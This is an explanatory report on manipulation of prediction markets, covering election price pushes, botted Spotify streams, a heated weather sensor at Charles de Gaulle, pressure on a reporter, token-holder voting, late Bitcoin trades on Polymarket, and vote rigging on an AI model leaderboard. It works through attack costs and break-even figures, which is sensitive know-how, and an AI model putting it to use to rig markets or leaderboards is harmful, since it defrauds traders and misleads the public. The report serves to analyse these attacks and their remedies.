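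The model also predicts that a push of a given size would last longer in a market with more money at stake, because traders would have to risk more to reverse it. Traders might also take an expensive purchase as a sign of inside knowledge. Rasooly and Rozzi have not tested this prediction. They suspect that repeated pushes would work better than their single trades, but that a very large push would look implausible and fail.

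### Large traders and their followers

In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election market with 100 ordinary traders and one very rich trader, or whale. In each round, the ordinary traders received a rough but unbiased signal of the candidate's true chance, updated their estimates and traded. The whale always overvalued the contract by about 10 cents. It needed about 40% of all the money to cause a substantial error in the price. The whale also increased the profits of well-informed traders, as Hanson and Oprea's argument implies.

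Smart and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the error once trading has settled:

price error = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's valuation.

A whale with 40% of the money and a valuation 10 points too high raises the price by 4 points. But a whale that is willing to lose money could buy as if victory were certain. If the true chance is 50%, its valuation is then 50 points too high, and by the same formula it needs only 8% of the money to raise the price by 4 points. The 40% figure therefore depends heavily on how far the simulated whale's valuation was from the true chance.

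The researchers also simulated followers, who treat the price as evidence of the candidate's chance of winning. With a whale holding 30% of the money, the price recovered almost as quickly when traders followed it a little or moderately. When they relied on it entirely, it swung back and forth and recovered more slowly. Following prolongs a false price less here than in Rasooly and Rozzi's model because most of these traders receive new evidence in every round, which keeps moving their estimates back towards the truth. A presidential race with daily polls is more like this simulation than an obscure local race is.

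A simulation like this can show which assumptions make a market fragile, but not how much money someone would need to move a price on Kalshi or Polymarket. Smart and colleagues note that the threshold would change with other settings. Their simulated traders also ignore how their own orders affect the price, which large traders on a real exchange would consider.

They recommend considering limits on trade size in election markets. The Iowa market capped each trader's investment at $500. In October 2024 Kalshi advertised individual trades of up to $7 million per contract, and up to $100 million for eligible investors such as corporations and investment firms. Polymarket had no binding cap, and because it let people trade under pseudonyms, traders could easily evade one by using several accounts.

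### From the price to the public

A false price can attract attention even if it lasts only a few minutes. The October 2004 attack on Bush's price failed to mislead the market, but it may have been cheap publicity. It took an investment of only about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, including in the *Wall Street Journal*. Rhode and Strumpf point out that a full-page advertisement in that newspaper would have cost $200,000. They estimate that the trader would have lost just over 10% of the investment by buying the contracts back immediately.

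When a race is close, a small push may be enough to change which candidate appears in headlines as the favorite. Raising a candidate's price from 48 to 52 cents adds only 4 points to the estimated chance of winning, but it moves that candidate from behind to ahead.

People have long believed that published odds affect votes. In 1916 Democrats accused their opponents of sending money to Wall Street to worsen Woodrow Wilson's odds. One prominent Democrat said that farmers in upstate New York were afraid to vote for Wilson in case he lost and others found out how they had voted. This was a partisan's claim and doesn't establish how voters behaved.

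The laboratory evidence is more direct, but it concerns forecasts rather than votes. In Deck and colleagues' sessions without manipulators, observers bet more on an outcome when its price rose. These observers had money at stake and little other information, whereas a voter may already have a strong preference.

Smart and colleagues cite research suggesting that polls can influence voters, and reports that some people use prediction markets alongside polls to judge public opinion. Published odds might therefore influence voters too, though not necessarily in the way a manipulator wants, since supporters who think victory is certain may stay at home. Smart and colleagues did not include voters' reactions in their simulation and describe the effect of these markets on elections as unresolved. The market experiments by Rhode and Strumpf and by Rasooly and Rozzi measured prices, not votes, turnout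 or donations.

Motives are also hard to establish. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examined individual trades in the 2012 presidential market on the exchange Intrade, and Rasooly and Rozzi cite it as evidence of an apparent manipulation attempt. In 2024 a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump through Polymarket temporarily raised Trump's odds and prompted public speculation about manipulation. But someone who sincerely thought the odds too low would have placed the same bet, and Trump won. To show that such a bet served a campaign, an investigator would need evidence from outside the market, such as messages or payments between the trader and the campaign.

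## Fake streams, a heated thermometer and pressure on a reporter

A trader who pushes up a candidate's price depends on other people believing it, but one who can change the settlement source only needs the false figure to last until the exchange pays out. In 2026, people suspected traders of manipulating a Spotify chart and a weather station near Paris, and traders also pressed a reporter to rewrite an article.

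### A song priced at 2.5 cents

In June 2026 Kalshi ran a market on which artists would have a number-one song on Spotify's US chart that month, even for a single day. "Earrings", by the singer Malcolm Todd, had been in the top five for weeks, but traders gave it only about a 2.5% chance of reaching first place by the end of June. On Monday 29 June its US streams rose about 70%, and it went from fourth to first, according to The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026).

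*‘The Whistleblower’ Explains* (Davies, 2026), by the trader who raised the alarm, is the fullest account. Davies lost $4,500 on the song and wants Kalshi to repay the traders who lost money, so the account gives one side of a dispute. Press reports agree with it on the main events.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday 28 June | Davies notices odd rises in US streams of two other songs, by Olivia Dean and Drake |
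| Monday 29 June | Davies warns Spotify and Kalshi, and asks Kalshi to delay the payout |
| Tuesday 30 June | The chart for Monday appears with "Earrings" first. Davies warns Kalshi again, and Kalshi pays out later that day |
| Wednesday 1 July | Spotify removes about 523,000 streams of "Earrings" |
| Thursday 2 July | The *Financial Times* reports the case, and Kalshi says it is investigating |

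According to Davies, 195 of the roughly 200 songs on the charts for both Saturday and Sunday lost streams on Sunday, which is normal, while the songs by Dean and Drake gained many, all of them in the United States. Davies also found a Polymarket account that held more than 100,000 contracts on Dean. Kalshi's head of enforcement promised to investigate but said the main problem was at Polymarket. But both exchanges used the same chart, so a trader on one could change the payouts on both. Neither Dean nor Drake reached first place. Polymarket offered no contract on Todd, so anyone who inflated "Earrings" to win a bet on one of these two exchanges must have bet on Kalshi.

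Davies calculated that the song's jump had a 1 in 77 octillion chance of happening at random, and *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* (Gil, 2026) repeats the figure. The calculation assumes that daily changes follow a bell curve, but a song can jump for ordinary reasons, such as a popular video. Spotify's finding that the streams were artificial is much better evidence.

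### How much the bet could have made

A contract bought at 2.5 cents pays 40 times its price, but buying many contracts pushes the price up. PYMNTS's *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation* cites the *Financial Times*'s estimate that people who bet on the song in the preceding week made about 20 times their stake, which implies an average price of about 5 cents.

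Davies reports that open interest in the song, meaning the contracts outstanding, rose from $2,000 to more than $70,000 in the days before the jump. If that figure counts contracts paying $1 each, the winners together collected about $70,000. At 5 cents each, the contracts cost them $3,500, for a profit of $66,500. If one person had held them all and been sure of success, they could have paid up to 12.7 cents each for 523,000 fake streams without losing money. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit after suspicious Kalshi activity* (2026) reports about $3 million in trading across the whole market, but most of that money was on other artists or changed hands more than once.

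No public evidence shows who ran the bots, or that whoever ran them had placed a bet. People also buy fake streams to collect royalties or promote a song. Complete Music Update notes that Spotify has confirmed the streams were artificial but has given no opinion on who was behind them. Nobody has suggested that Todd or Todd's team was involved. Kalshi told Davies before the payout that it had seen no trader benefiting suspiciously. Davies replies that somebody bought the extra contracts, and that Kalshi can see who. The public can't check either statement, because Kalshi, unlike Polymarket, does not publish its users' trades.

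### Why Kalshi paid, and what followed

Kalshi's enforcement chief told Davies that only Spotify could say whether the streams were genuine, and that other people had suggested plausible innocent explanations. Kalshi paid out minutes later. Davies argues that if only Spotify could say, Kalshi should have waited for Spotify to do so.

Kalshi's standard terms suggest it could have waited. Its *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing* (2024), a filing with the US regulator of these exchanges, sets out the rules for contracts on daily and weekly Spotify charts. Kalshi reads the chart at 10 a.m. Eastern time after Spotify publishes it, ignores any later revision, and normally settles by the next day. But it may choose to open a review before settling. *STREAMRANK*, Kalshi's general terms for contracts on streaming charts, contains similar clauses. The June contract may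 have had its own terms, but Kalshi was evidently not bound to pay quickly. According to Davies, Kalshi took three days to pay on another artist's number one that month, and more than a week to pay on a third artist's.

Most press reports say the song fell to fourth after Spotify removed the streams. Davies says that Spotify corrected only the song's running total and never revises a daily chart, so "Earrings" remains first for 29 June. A corrected chart may therefore never appear, even if a contract's rules require corrected data.

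Spotify asked Kalshi and Polymarket to remove its logo and make clear that it was not their partner. A person at Spotify told *The Hollywood Reporter* that the company would add checks before publishing its charts. Three weeks before the incident, Kalshi had announced that it would give a risk score to markets that were more vulnerable to manipulation. According to Davies, Kalshi stopped opening new Spotify markets after the incident but kept the July market open. By 26 July, Davies had received no further reply, and Kalshi had not published a finding or reversed the payout.

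### Why counts of user actions are exposed

Music charts count plays by bots along with plays by listeners until someone identifies the fake ones. The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) describes music contracts as unusually vulnerable to manipulation because fake streams are fairly cheap and people can generate them from almost anywhere.

The contract's deadline also helps the attacker, who can concentrate fake streams on the one day the song must be first, whereas raising its total for the year would take months of them. If the song is already fourth, genuine listeners have supplied most of the streams it needs. Castle gives the example of a Polymarket contract on the most-watched Twitch streamer of July 2026, which settled on another website's ranking at noon on 31 July. If two streamers were close that morning, an attacker would know how many viewing hours were needed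 and how long the fake viewers had to go undetected.

Platforms usually publish counts quickly and investigate later. They may need days to discover that one person controls thousands of accounts, because each account can look normal by itself. An attacker can also build up accounts long before any bet and reuse them, which makes each attack cheaper. The platform has little reason to look for such accounts if they earn no royalties and gain no visible advantage on the site.

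A false count can also produce real activity. Suppose 500,000 fake streams take a song to the top of a chart, where it attracts 50,000 plays from people who would not otherwise have heard it. If the platform deletes the fake streams, the genuine plays remain, so the corrected count is still higher than it would have been without the attack. Those plays may also lead the recommender to offer the song to more people.

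Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans* points out that courts have convicted people who used bots to collect streaming royalties, while faking a like or a follow rarely has criminal consequences. Contracts on likes may therefore be more tempting to manipulate than contracts on streams. The newsletter also describes bets on "mindshare", an AI-generated score for how much attention something gets online. People found the score so easy to manipulate that its makers changed their method twice before the betting began.

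### Votes for the best AI model

Polymarket has a contract on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. It will settle according to Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 31 December. Arena is a website that ranks models by users' votes. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then reveals the models' names.

Hiding the models' names makes it harder to vote for a chosen company, but models have recognizable styles. In a small informal test, Castle asked similar questions repeatedly and found that answers from Google's models often opened in the same way, while Anthropic's had a different structure. This doesn't show that anyone can identify models reliably, but an attacker who skipped the doubtful cases could succeed with guesses only somewhat better than chance.

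Castle summarizes two studies of such attacks. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* ran simulations using 1.7 million past votes from the site and found that a few hundred extra votes could raise a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that an attacker could manipulate a simulated leaderboard with weak protection using about a thousand votes. Its researchers then worked with Arena on defences, including logins, limits on how fast people can vote, and ways to detect bots and malicious users.

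Those defences make an attack more expensive, so neither study shows what one would cost now. The two figures do show that the number of votes needed is a small obstacle for an attacker who can get them counted. They also suggest that a close race would be the easiest to change. If two companies' models had almost equal scores on 31 December, a few false votes could decide every contract in the market.

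### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

In April 2026, Polymarket's contracts on the day's highest temperature in Paris depended on one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On two evenings, the station recorded sudden jumps in temperature. The times and temperatures below come from Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*, a Romanian report based on an article in *The New York Times*.

| | 6 April | 15 April |
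|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 17.8°C | 16.1°C at 9 p.m. |
| Peak | 21.1°C at 7 p.m. | 22.2°C at 9.30 p.m. |
| Afterwards | Fell slowly over the next hour | 16.1°C at 10 p.m. |

Other outlets give somewhat different temperatures and timings, but they agree that each jump was brief and set the high for the day. No neighbouring station recorded a similar jump. Two meteorologists told French media that natural causes could hardly explain the readings, and suggested that someone had held a heating device near the sensor.

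Polymarket users bet nearly $1.4 million on the temperature on 6 and 15 April. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) puts the suspicious winnings at about $14,000 on the first day and $20,000 on the second, while the French technology site Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) gives $16,500 for the first. The winner on 6 April had opened the account only days before.

Ta Nea also reports that Bubblemaps, a company that analyses blockchain records, found a trader who bought contracts shortly before the second jump and made 180 times the stake. A return that large implies a price of about half a cent per $1 of payout, so $111 would buy contracts that pay out $20,000. Other traders would have sold contracts against the existing high for so little because a day's high rarely changes late in the evening. An attacker therefore gains most by waiting until everyone else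 considers the question settled.

The same isolated anomaly happened twice within ten days, and somebody bought just before one of the jumps. Chance is a poor explanation for this, even though somebody will sometimes win on a very unlikely result when so many people are betting. The pattern is good circumstantial evidence of tampering, but it doesn't identify who did it.

Météo-France, the national weather service, confirmed to DL News that it had examined the instrument and its data and then filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. In France, this offence carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Such tampering could harm more than bettors, since airports use temperature readings to calculate take-off distances and decide whether aircraft need de-icing.

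On 19 April Polymarket switched to a station at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, without announcing the change publicly. It did not reverse the payouts. Critics pointed out that it still relied on a single station. The old station stood beside a public road, behind a one-metre fence, with no camera pointing at it. Clubic reported in late April that the police had made no arrests. In early July, Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026) added only that the French authorities had investigated whether somebody tampered with the device.

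If the suspicion is correct, the Paris case is a pure case of settlement manipulation, because heating the sensor changed the reading but not the temperature of the city. Investigators could compare the reading with those from other stations, but only Spotify has the records needed to tell fake streams from real ones.

### When a person is the settlement source

Many contracts depend on news reports, because no instrument can measure whether a government has agreed to a deal or a missile has hit its target. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground in Israel. A Polymarket contract on Iranian strikes did not count missiles that Israel had intercepted, so its payout could depend on whether this one had been intercepted. Fabian said he received messages asking him to correct the article to say that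 only fragments of an intercepted missile had landed, and then threats when he left it unchanged.

The people messaging Fabian might have won their bets if he had rewritten one sentence of his article, even though they could not change where the missile had landed. An attacker who heats a thermometer risks a charge of tampering, while a trader who asks for a correction can pretend to be an ordinary reader who spotted a mistake. Reporters have to take such requests seriously because some point out real errors. Banning journalists from betting on their own stories would not have helped Fabian, because the pressure came from other people who had bet.

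Someone also has to decide the result from the reports. On Polymarket's main exchange, a person proposes a result and puts down a deposit, and the result stands unless someone else puts down a deposit to dispute it. If the dispute continues, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA vote. Votes count in proportion to tokens, and voters may hold contracts on the question they are judging. Buterin's moderator Doug, who could bet on a post and then decide the verdict, had the same conflict of interest.

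Suppose a voter owns 100,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the verdict is "yes", and her tokens raise the chance of that verdict from 40% to 60%. Her vote raises her average payout by $20,000. UMA takes a small part of the tokens of anyone who votes with the minority. If she has tokens worth $500,000 and would lose 0.1% of them, the penalty is only $500. The risk of a scandal that damaged confidence in the token might restrain her more, but the token's price would have to fall by 4% to cancel her gain. The penalty can even discourage honesty, since a voter who expects the others to choose the wrong answer can avoid it by joining them.

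In March 2025 Polymarket users could bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The market attracted about $7 million in trading. UMA's voters settled it as "yes" although the two governments had not signed a deal. Traders accused one large holder of UMA tokens of casting about a quarter of the votes through several accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result was contrary to what its users expected but refused refunds. The vote does not prove that the large holder had money on the outcome, and voters could sincerely disagree about what counted as an agreement.

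### What the remedies cost

No single remedy would have dealt with all of these cases, and each has a price for traders who have done nothing wrong.

| Remedy | Where it helps most | Main cost to honest traders |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for corrected data | Counts that the platform checks for bots | Their money is tied up for longer |
| Using several sources | Temperatures and other facts that many people can measure | The contract may pay on something they did not mean to bet on |
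| Capping the market | Figures that are expensive to falsify | They earn less from good information |
| Barring interested judges | Disputes decided by vote | Fewer knowledgeable people can vote |

If Kalshi had waited one more day, it would have learned what Spotify had found. Davies often put about $200,000 into near-certain bets on artists to earn around $2,000 within days. At 4% annual interest, holding that sum for another week costs $153. That is affordable, although a trader who relies on quickly reusing the same money would lose more.

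A contract also has to specify what happens if the source finds fraud. It could pay according to the corrected figure, but Spotify may not publish a corrected daily chart. It could cancel all bets and return the money, but then a trader who was about to lose could buy obvious bots to get a refund. If any complaint could stop a payout, losing traders would complain. The exchange could avoid this by setting a fixed waiting period before paying out any contract on user actions, and could extend it when the platform confirms that it is investigating.

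If the Paris contracts had used the middle reading of three stations, and the other two had recorded highs of 18.0°C and 18.4°C on 15 April, the false 22.2°C would have changed the result at most from 18.0°C to 18.4°C. An attacker would have had to heat two sensors to change it more. But an airline that wanted protection against heat at Charles de Gaulle would then hold a contract on the middle reading of three stations instead of the airport's own temperature. Small changes could also still alter the result of contracts with narrow temperature bands.

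Averaging readings over time, as some cryptocurrency contracts do with prices, would protect against a short jump. A 6°C rise that reverses within an hour adds only about 0.1°C to the day's average. The Paris contracts paid on the day's maximum, which a single false reading can determine. Neither method is as useful for streams. Websites that republish Spotify's numbers are not independent of Spotify, and other music services have different listeners.

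Kalshi's 2024 terms limited each trader to $25,000 on each artist or song. Suppose this means 25,000 contracts. If a $30,000 bot campaign raises a song's chance of winning from 5% to 90%, it adds $21,250 to the value of a full position, which is less than the campaign costs. Two people who each hold the maximum and share the cost would together gain $42,500 and make a profit. *STREAMRANK* instead sets $25,000 as an accountability level, which normally means the exchange may question a larger position or order the trader to reduce it.

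Castle recommends capping the size of the whole market based on the estimated cost of an attack. In this example, the attack breaks even at about 35,300 contracts, so the exchange would have to keep the total below that number, including contracts on other exchanges that use the same chart. A market that small gives an honest analyst little reward for studying the charts, and it may leave a false price uncorrected for longer.

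An exchange could forbid anyone with a position in a contract to vote on disputes about it. This is hard to enforce when people trade and vote under pseudonyms, because a voter can bet through another account or ask a friend to do it. The ban would also exclude people who have learned the contract's rules, often because they have money at stake. A panel of named, paid judges would be easier to check, but traders would have to pay for it and trust whoever appointed it.

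An exchange can also decline to offer a contract. In July 2026 Kalshi dropped a plan for contracts on flight cancellations the day after they were due to start, as Roberts (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Social media users had warned that bettors might cause trouble at airports, and FlightAware, a flight-tracking company, had refused to let Kalshi use its data to settle the bets. The decision removed a reason to disrupt flights, but it also meant that travellers could not use the contracts to insure themselves against cancellations.

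## Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts

A trader can change a settlement figure without falsifying anything. If a contract pays according to the price of Bitcoin at noon, someone who holds it can buy Bitcoin just before noon to push the price up, and the price feed will correctly report the higher price. This problem can arise in any cash-settled contract, which pays money according to an asset's price instead of delivering the asset. Dai and colleagues cite research on the problem from as early as 1992. They could measure it unusually closely in their own study of Polymarket (November 2026 version) because Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain.

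### The contract and the two-step trade

Polymarket opens a new round of Bitcoin betting every five minutes, day and night. An "up" contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of the round is at least as high as at the start, and a "down" contract pays $1 otherwise. Trading began on 12 February 2026. By March, trading volume had exceeded $60 million in a single day, according to Fortune's *betting on 5 minute swings on bitcoin price are the hot new* (2026).

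Until August, each round settled on two price readings, one at the start and one at the end, from Chainlink, which supplies prices to blockchain programs. Several companies each calculate an average price across many exchanges, giving larger trades more weight. Chainlink's independent operators each take the median of these averages, and the network publishes the median of the operators' figures. Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* argues that the data are reliable enough to make a dispute period unnecessary.

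Pooling prices protects traders against a faulty or dishonest source, but not against a real change in the price. Binance is the largest Bitcoin exchange, and traders who buy Bitcoin where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive keep the pooled price within a few hundredths of a percent of Binance's. A large purchase on Binance therefore moves both prices.

To manipulate a round, a trader first buys contracts on one side, say "up". If Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price in the last few seconds, she then buys enough Bitcoin to raise the price above that level, and she can sell that Bitcoin afterwards. A small price change can be enough to change the outcome, because half of all rounds ended with Bitcoin within 0.066% of its starting price, or $46 if one bitcoin costs $70,000.

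Suppose a trader holds 10,000 "up" contracts, each paying $1 if she wins, and buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin would raise her chance of winning from 30% to 70%. The purchase adds $4,000 to her average payout. If she resells the Bitcoin for 0.1% less than it cost her, including fees, she loses $1,700 and is still $2,300 better off on average. False prices faded within hours in some earlier experiments, but a round lasts only five minutes.

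### Why the manipulator holds back

Dai and colleagues built a model that reduces a round to four steps.

1. Someone buys a contract on Polymarket. This is usually an ordinary bettor but sometimes the manipulator, who knows nothing special about Bitcoin.
2. Someone buys or sells Bitcoin. This trader may know whether Bitcoin is really worth more or less than its current price, or may be trading at random.
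3. Just before the round ends, another order for Bitcoin can arrive. If the manipulator bought the contract, only she can trade now. Otherwise the order comes from an ordinary trader, as in step 2.
4. The contract pays according to the resulting Bitcoin price plus a little random noise, because the manipulator can't control the price feed exactly.

Each market has a market maker that takes the other side of every trade. Competition forces market makers to set the price at what they think the asset is worth, given the order they have just received.

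In the paper's numerical example, Bitcoin's true value is either $1 above or $1 below its starting price (the scale is artificial), and 30% of ordinary Bitcoin orders come from someone who knows which. A purchase in step 2 therefore raises the price by 30 cents, and a sale lowers it by 30 cents. A manipulator with an "up" contract buys Bitcoin to push the price up only if it has fallen. If it has risen, the contract will pay anyway, and buying would only cost her money.

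She also limits how often she takes part, because taking part more often makes each push weaker. Her orders contain no information about Bitcoin's value, so the market maker raises the price less after a late purchase if he suspects it is hers. In the example, she earns the most by being the buyer of about 4% of contracts. This assumes a single manipulator who considers her own effect on prices. One who ignored it would keep taking part until her profit disappeared, and competition among many manipulators might have the same result.

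### Easier trading, a worse price, and who pays

Someone who buys Bitcoin late, after an earlier sale, pays the starting price if there is no manipulator and 2.6 cents less if there is one. Manipulation makes Bitcoin easier to trade, because market makers mainly worry about losing money to people who know more than they do, and the manipulator doesn't. It also makes Bitcoin's price less informative, because a late purchase that would have signalled good news may be only an attempt to win a bet. The model probably exaggerates this loss of information, because the manipulator replaces any informed trader in the last step, whereas both could trade on a real exchange.

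Ordinary bettors lose money to this even if the manipulator never trades in their round. A late purchase by someone else no longer brings Bitcoin all the way back to its starting price, so an "up" contract that costs 50 cents pays out 47% of the time instead of 50%. Of every dollar that ordinary bettors lose in the example, the manipulator spends 20 cents on pushing Bitcoin's price and keeps 7 cents as profit, and Polymarket's market maker gets the other 73 cents. Competition would normally drive the contract's price below 50 cents, but the market maker would then be offering to buy contracts for more than he sells them for. The market maker's windfall depends on the simplest version of the model, in which one ordinary Bitcoin order arrives before the last step, and it disappears if two arrive.

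### What changed after the launch

The rounds run on a fixed clock, so their launch gave Bitcoin traders a new deadline every five minutes. Dai and colleagues used this as a natural experiment. They compared Binance's records for the first 56 days of five-minute rounds with those for the 100 days before Polymarket launched any contracts of this type (July to October 2025). They divided each five-minute period into ten-second intervals and measured the net order flow in each, which is the difference between aggressive purchases and aggressive sales.

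After the launch, net order flow in the last ten seconds rose 50% relative to the earlier part of the period. Price changes in those seconds were 15% larger, and market makers offered 5% more Bitcoin near the current price, as the model predicts. About a tenth of the price change in those seconds reversed in the next ten, which did not happen before the launch. A price change caused by real news should last, so the reversal suggests that some of this trading had another purpose.

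Bitcoin trading may have changed in other ways between 2025 and 2026, so comparisons among rounds in the same weeks are more convincing. A manipulator has reason to push Bitcoin's price mainly when the result is still open. In about 6% of rounds, an "up" contract cost between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left. The final jump in net order flow was 3.9 times as large in these near-even rounds as in the others, and about a quarter of the price change reversed. Binance's market makers offered 19% more Bitcoin in the final seconds of near-even rounds than in other rounds, while Polymarket's cut their offers by 64%, presumably to avoid selling contracts to someone about to push the price.

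In 11 cases, a five-minute and a fifteen-minute contract ended at the same moment with both near even odds, so one push could win two bets. The final jump in these cases was about 48 times as large as in rounds that were already decided and ended alone. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a larger jump is consistent with manipulation.

### How often the pushes worked

To find the rounds with the largest pushes, Dai and colleagues divided the net order flow in the last ten seconds by its typical level earlier in the same round. They labelled the top tenth of rounds (1,613 of 16,073) as manipulated. In these rounds, net order flow averaged $1.7 million in the last ten seconds, compared with $18,000 in a typical earlier interval.

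This measure uses only Binance's data, so the result of a bet can't affect whether the round is flagged. Even so, 19% of the flagged rounds were near even, compared with 4% of the others. Flagged rounds were also more common at night and on weekends, when trading is thinner.

The table shows how often the less likely side won.

| Price of the favourite with ten seconds left | Underdog wins in other rounds | Underdog wins after a push in its favour |
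|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% |

A nearly certain favourite lost 34% of the time when a large late trade went against it, compared with 1% normally. Anyone who knew such a trade was coming could pay less than 10 cents for a contract against the favourite, worth 34 cents on average.

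These figures show that late trades can change the result, but not why people made them. Someone who bought Bitcoin because of real news would also help "up" to win. The number of flagged rounds can't be used to estimate how many people manipulated the price, because the researchers chose to flag a tenth of rounds. When the favourite cost at least 90 cents, it would almost always have won anyway, yet 300 of the 604 large trades went in its favour. The model gives nobody a reason to make such trades. Some of these traders may have been defending their bets against an expected push the other way, but others probably had no stake in Polymarket.

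### Who gained and who lost

Polymarket's records identify wallets, which are accounts on the blockchain, but not their owners. Dai and colleagues called a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five flagged rounds and made a total of at least $2,000 in them. They classed a wallet as a market maker if it traded often, mostly waited for others to accept its offers, and ended rounds with little to gain or lose from either outcome. They counted all other wallets as retail traders.

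| Group | Wallets | Profit in flagged rounds | Profit in other rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Retail and others | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

SMU, the Singapore university where Yu teaches, has published a much lower estimate of $1.28 million, which predates the November version of the paper.

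The method is partly circular. Choosing wallets because they profited in flagged rounds guarantees that they will show a profit there, and among 243,000 wallets, some would qualify by luck. It also guarantees that the rest look worse, because trading these contracts only moves money between traders, and removing the winners from a group leaves mostly losers. Together, the manipulators and retail traders gained $0.6 million in flagged rounds.

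Dai and colleagues point out that the manipulators made an average of $5,096 in each flagged round but $6 in each of the others. Luck could produce the same contrast, because wallets that were lucky in one set of rounds should do no better than average in another. The researchers also tried 20 combinations of thresholds, which put the manipulators' profit between $4.1 million and $10.0 million, but every combination selected wallets by profit. A stronger test would choose wallets using half the flagged rounds and measure their profit in the other half.

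The $8.2 million also leaves out Polymarket's fees and any losses on Binance. If each Bitcoin purchase and sale cost 0.1%, a $1.7 million push would cost about $3,400, or two thirds of the average gain per flagged round. Large traders may pay much less. The Binance data don't include traders' names, so nobody has shown that the owners of these wallets placed the Bitcoin orders. Some owners may have learned to expect other people's pushes and bet on them.

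### Could it have been hedging?

The late trades might have an innocent explanation. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can protect himself by buying Bitcoin. If he does this just before the round ends, he may push the price up without meaning to change the result.

Dai and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that market makers were hedging. First, when one side is nearly certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects a contract's value, so a market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet large trades overturned many of these rounds. Second, in rounds with an upward push, market makers gradually sold about 1,350 more "up" contracts than they bought. Hedgers would have bought Bitcoin as they sold the contracts, but matching purchases didn't appear until the end. Third, a market maker who is short 1,350 contracts can lose at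 most $1,350, which hardly justifies buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin.

The argument about size is weaker for near-even rounds. Bitcoin typically moved about 0.02% in the last ten seconds, so an extra 0.01% could change an even contract's chance of paying by about 18 percentage points. That change is worth nearly $250 on 1,350 contracts, and fully offsetting it would take roughly $2.5 million of Bitcoin. But even at a fee of 0.05% each way, buying and reselling that much Bitcoin would cost $2,500, more than the market maker could lose on the contracts. Hedging may therefore explain a few of the late trades, but it explains most of them poorly.

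### Longer rounds

A longer round gives Bitcoin's price more time to move away from its starting point, so a small push is less likely to change the result. In the model, when an even number of ordinary Bitcoin orders arrives before the last step, a push is profitable only if there were exactly as many purchases as sales. In the example, the chance of this is 15% after 10 orders and 3.5% after 30. If orders arrive at a steady rate, tripling the round's length therefore cuts the manipulator's expected profit by more than three quarters.

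Dai and colleagues originally presented a longer contract as the remedy. Polymarket had launched a fifteen-minute version in October 2025, four months before the five-minute one, using the same price feed. The researchers compared its settlement times with other five-minute marks, adjusting for trading programs that are always active on the quarter-hour. The fifteen-minute contract increased net order flow in the last ten seconds by only 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. The researchers found no clear effect on the size of price changes and no extra reversal. In 229 near-even cases, net order flow rose by only 27% more than in the others.

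But that test ended before the five-minute contract began, and later data are less reassuring. After February, both contracts ended together with only the fifteen-minute one near even 132 times. In those cases, the final jump in net order flow was about three times as large as when neither was near even, and more of the price change reversed. Traders who had learned to push five-minute rounds may have begun to push fifteen-minute ones too. Longer rounds give traders fewer opportunities to do this, but near-even rounds are still vulnerable.

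### Averaging the price

On 7 August 2026 Polymarket stopped settling on single readings and began to use averages over time. From 14 August, both the starting and final prices in a five-minute round were averages over the preceding 60 seconds. Suppose Bitcoin trades at P for 50 seconds, and a manipulator then holds it at P + d for the last ten. The average is

(50P + 10(P + d)) / 60 = P + d/6.

A ten-second push therefore moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. To raise the settlement price by 0.03%, she must raise Bitcoin's price by 0.18% for ten seconds or by 0.03% for the whole minute. Both cost more than a brief push of 0.03%. She could push at the start of the minute and hope the price stays up, but she would then have to act before knowing whether the push was needed.

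Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the 79 days from 14 August to 31 October. Before the change, the final jump in net order flow was 3.3 times as large in near-even rounds as in others. Afterwards, they detected no difference. Late trades also stopped changing results. Before the change, underdogs priced at 10 cents or less won 27% of the time after a large late trade in their favour, compared with 0.7% in other rounds. Afterwards, the figures were 2.5% and 2.0%. For the later period, the researchers measured the odds 60 seconds before the end of each round, when the averaging begins.

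They also applied their profit rule to the 79 days before the change to get a new list of 921 wallets, then followed those wallets after the change.

| | Before averaging | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets still trading | 921 | 323 |
| Total profit in flagged rounds | $7.4 million | $8,000 |
| Average profit per flagged round | $3,168 | $6 |

Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because the researchers chose wallets that had done well earlier, partly by luck. The underdogs' results are better evidence that averaging worked, because they don't depend on which wallets the researchers chose.

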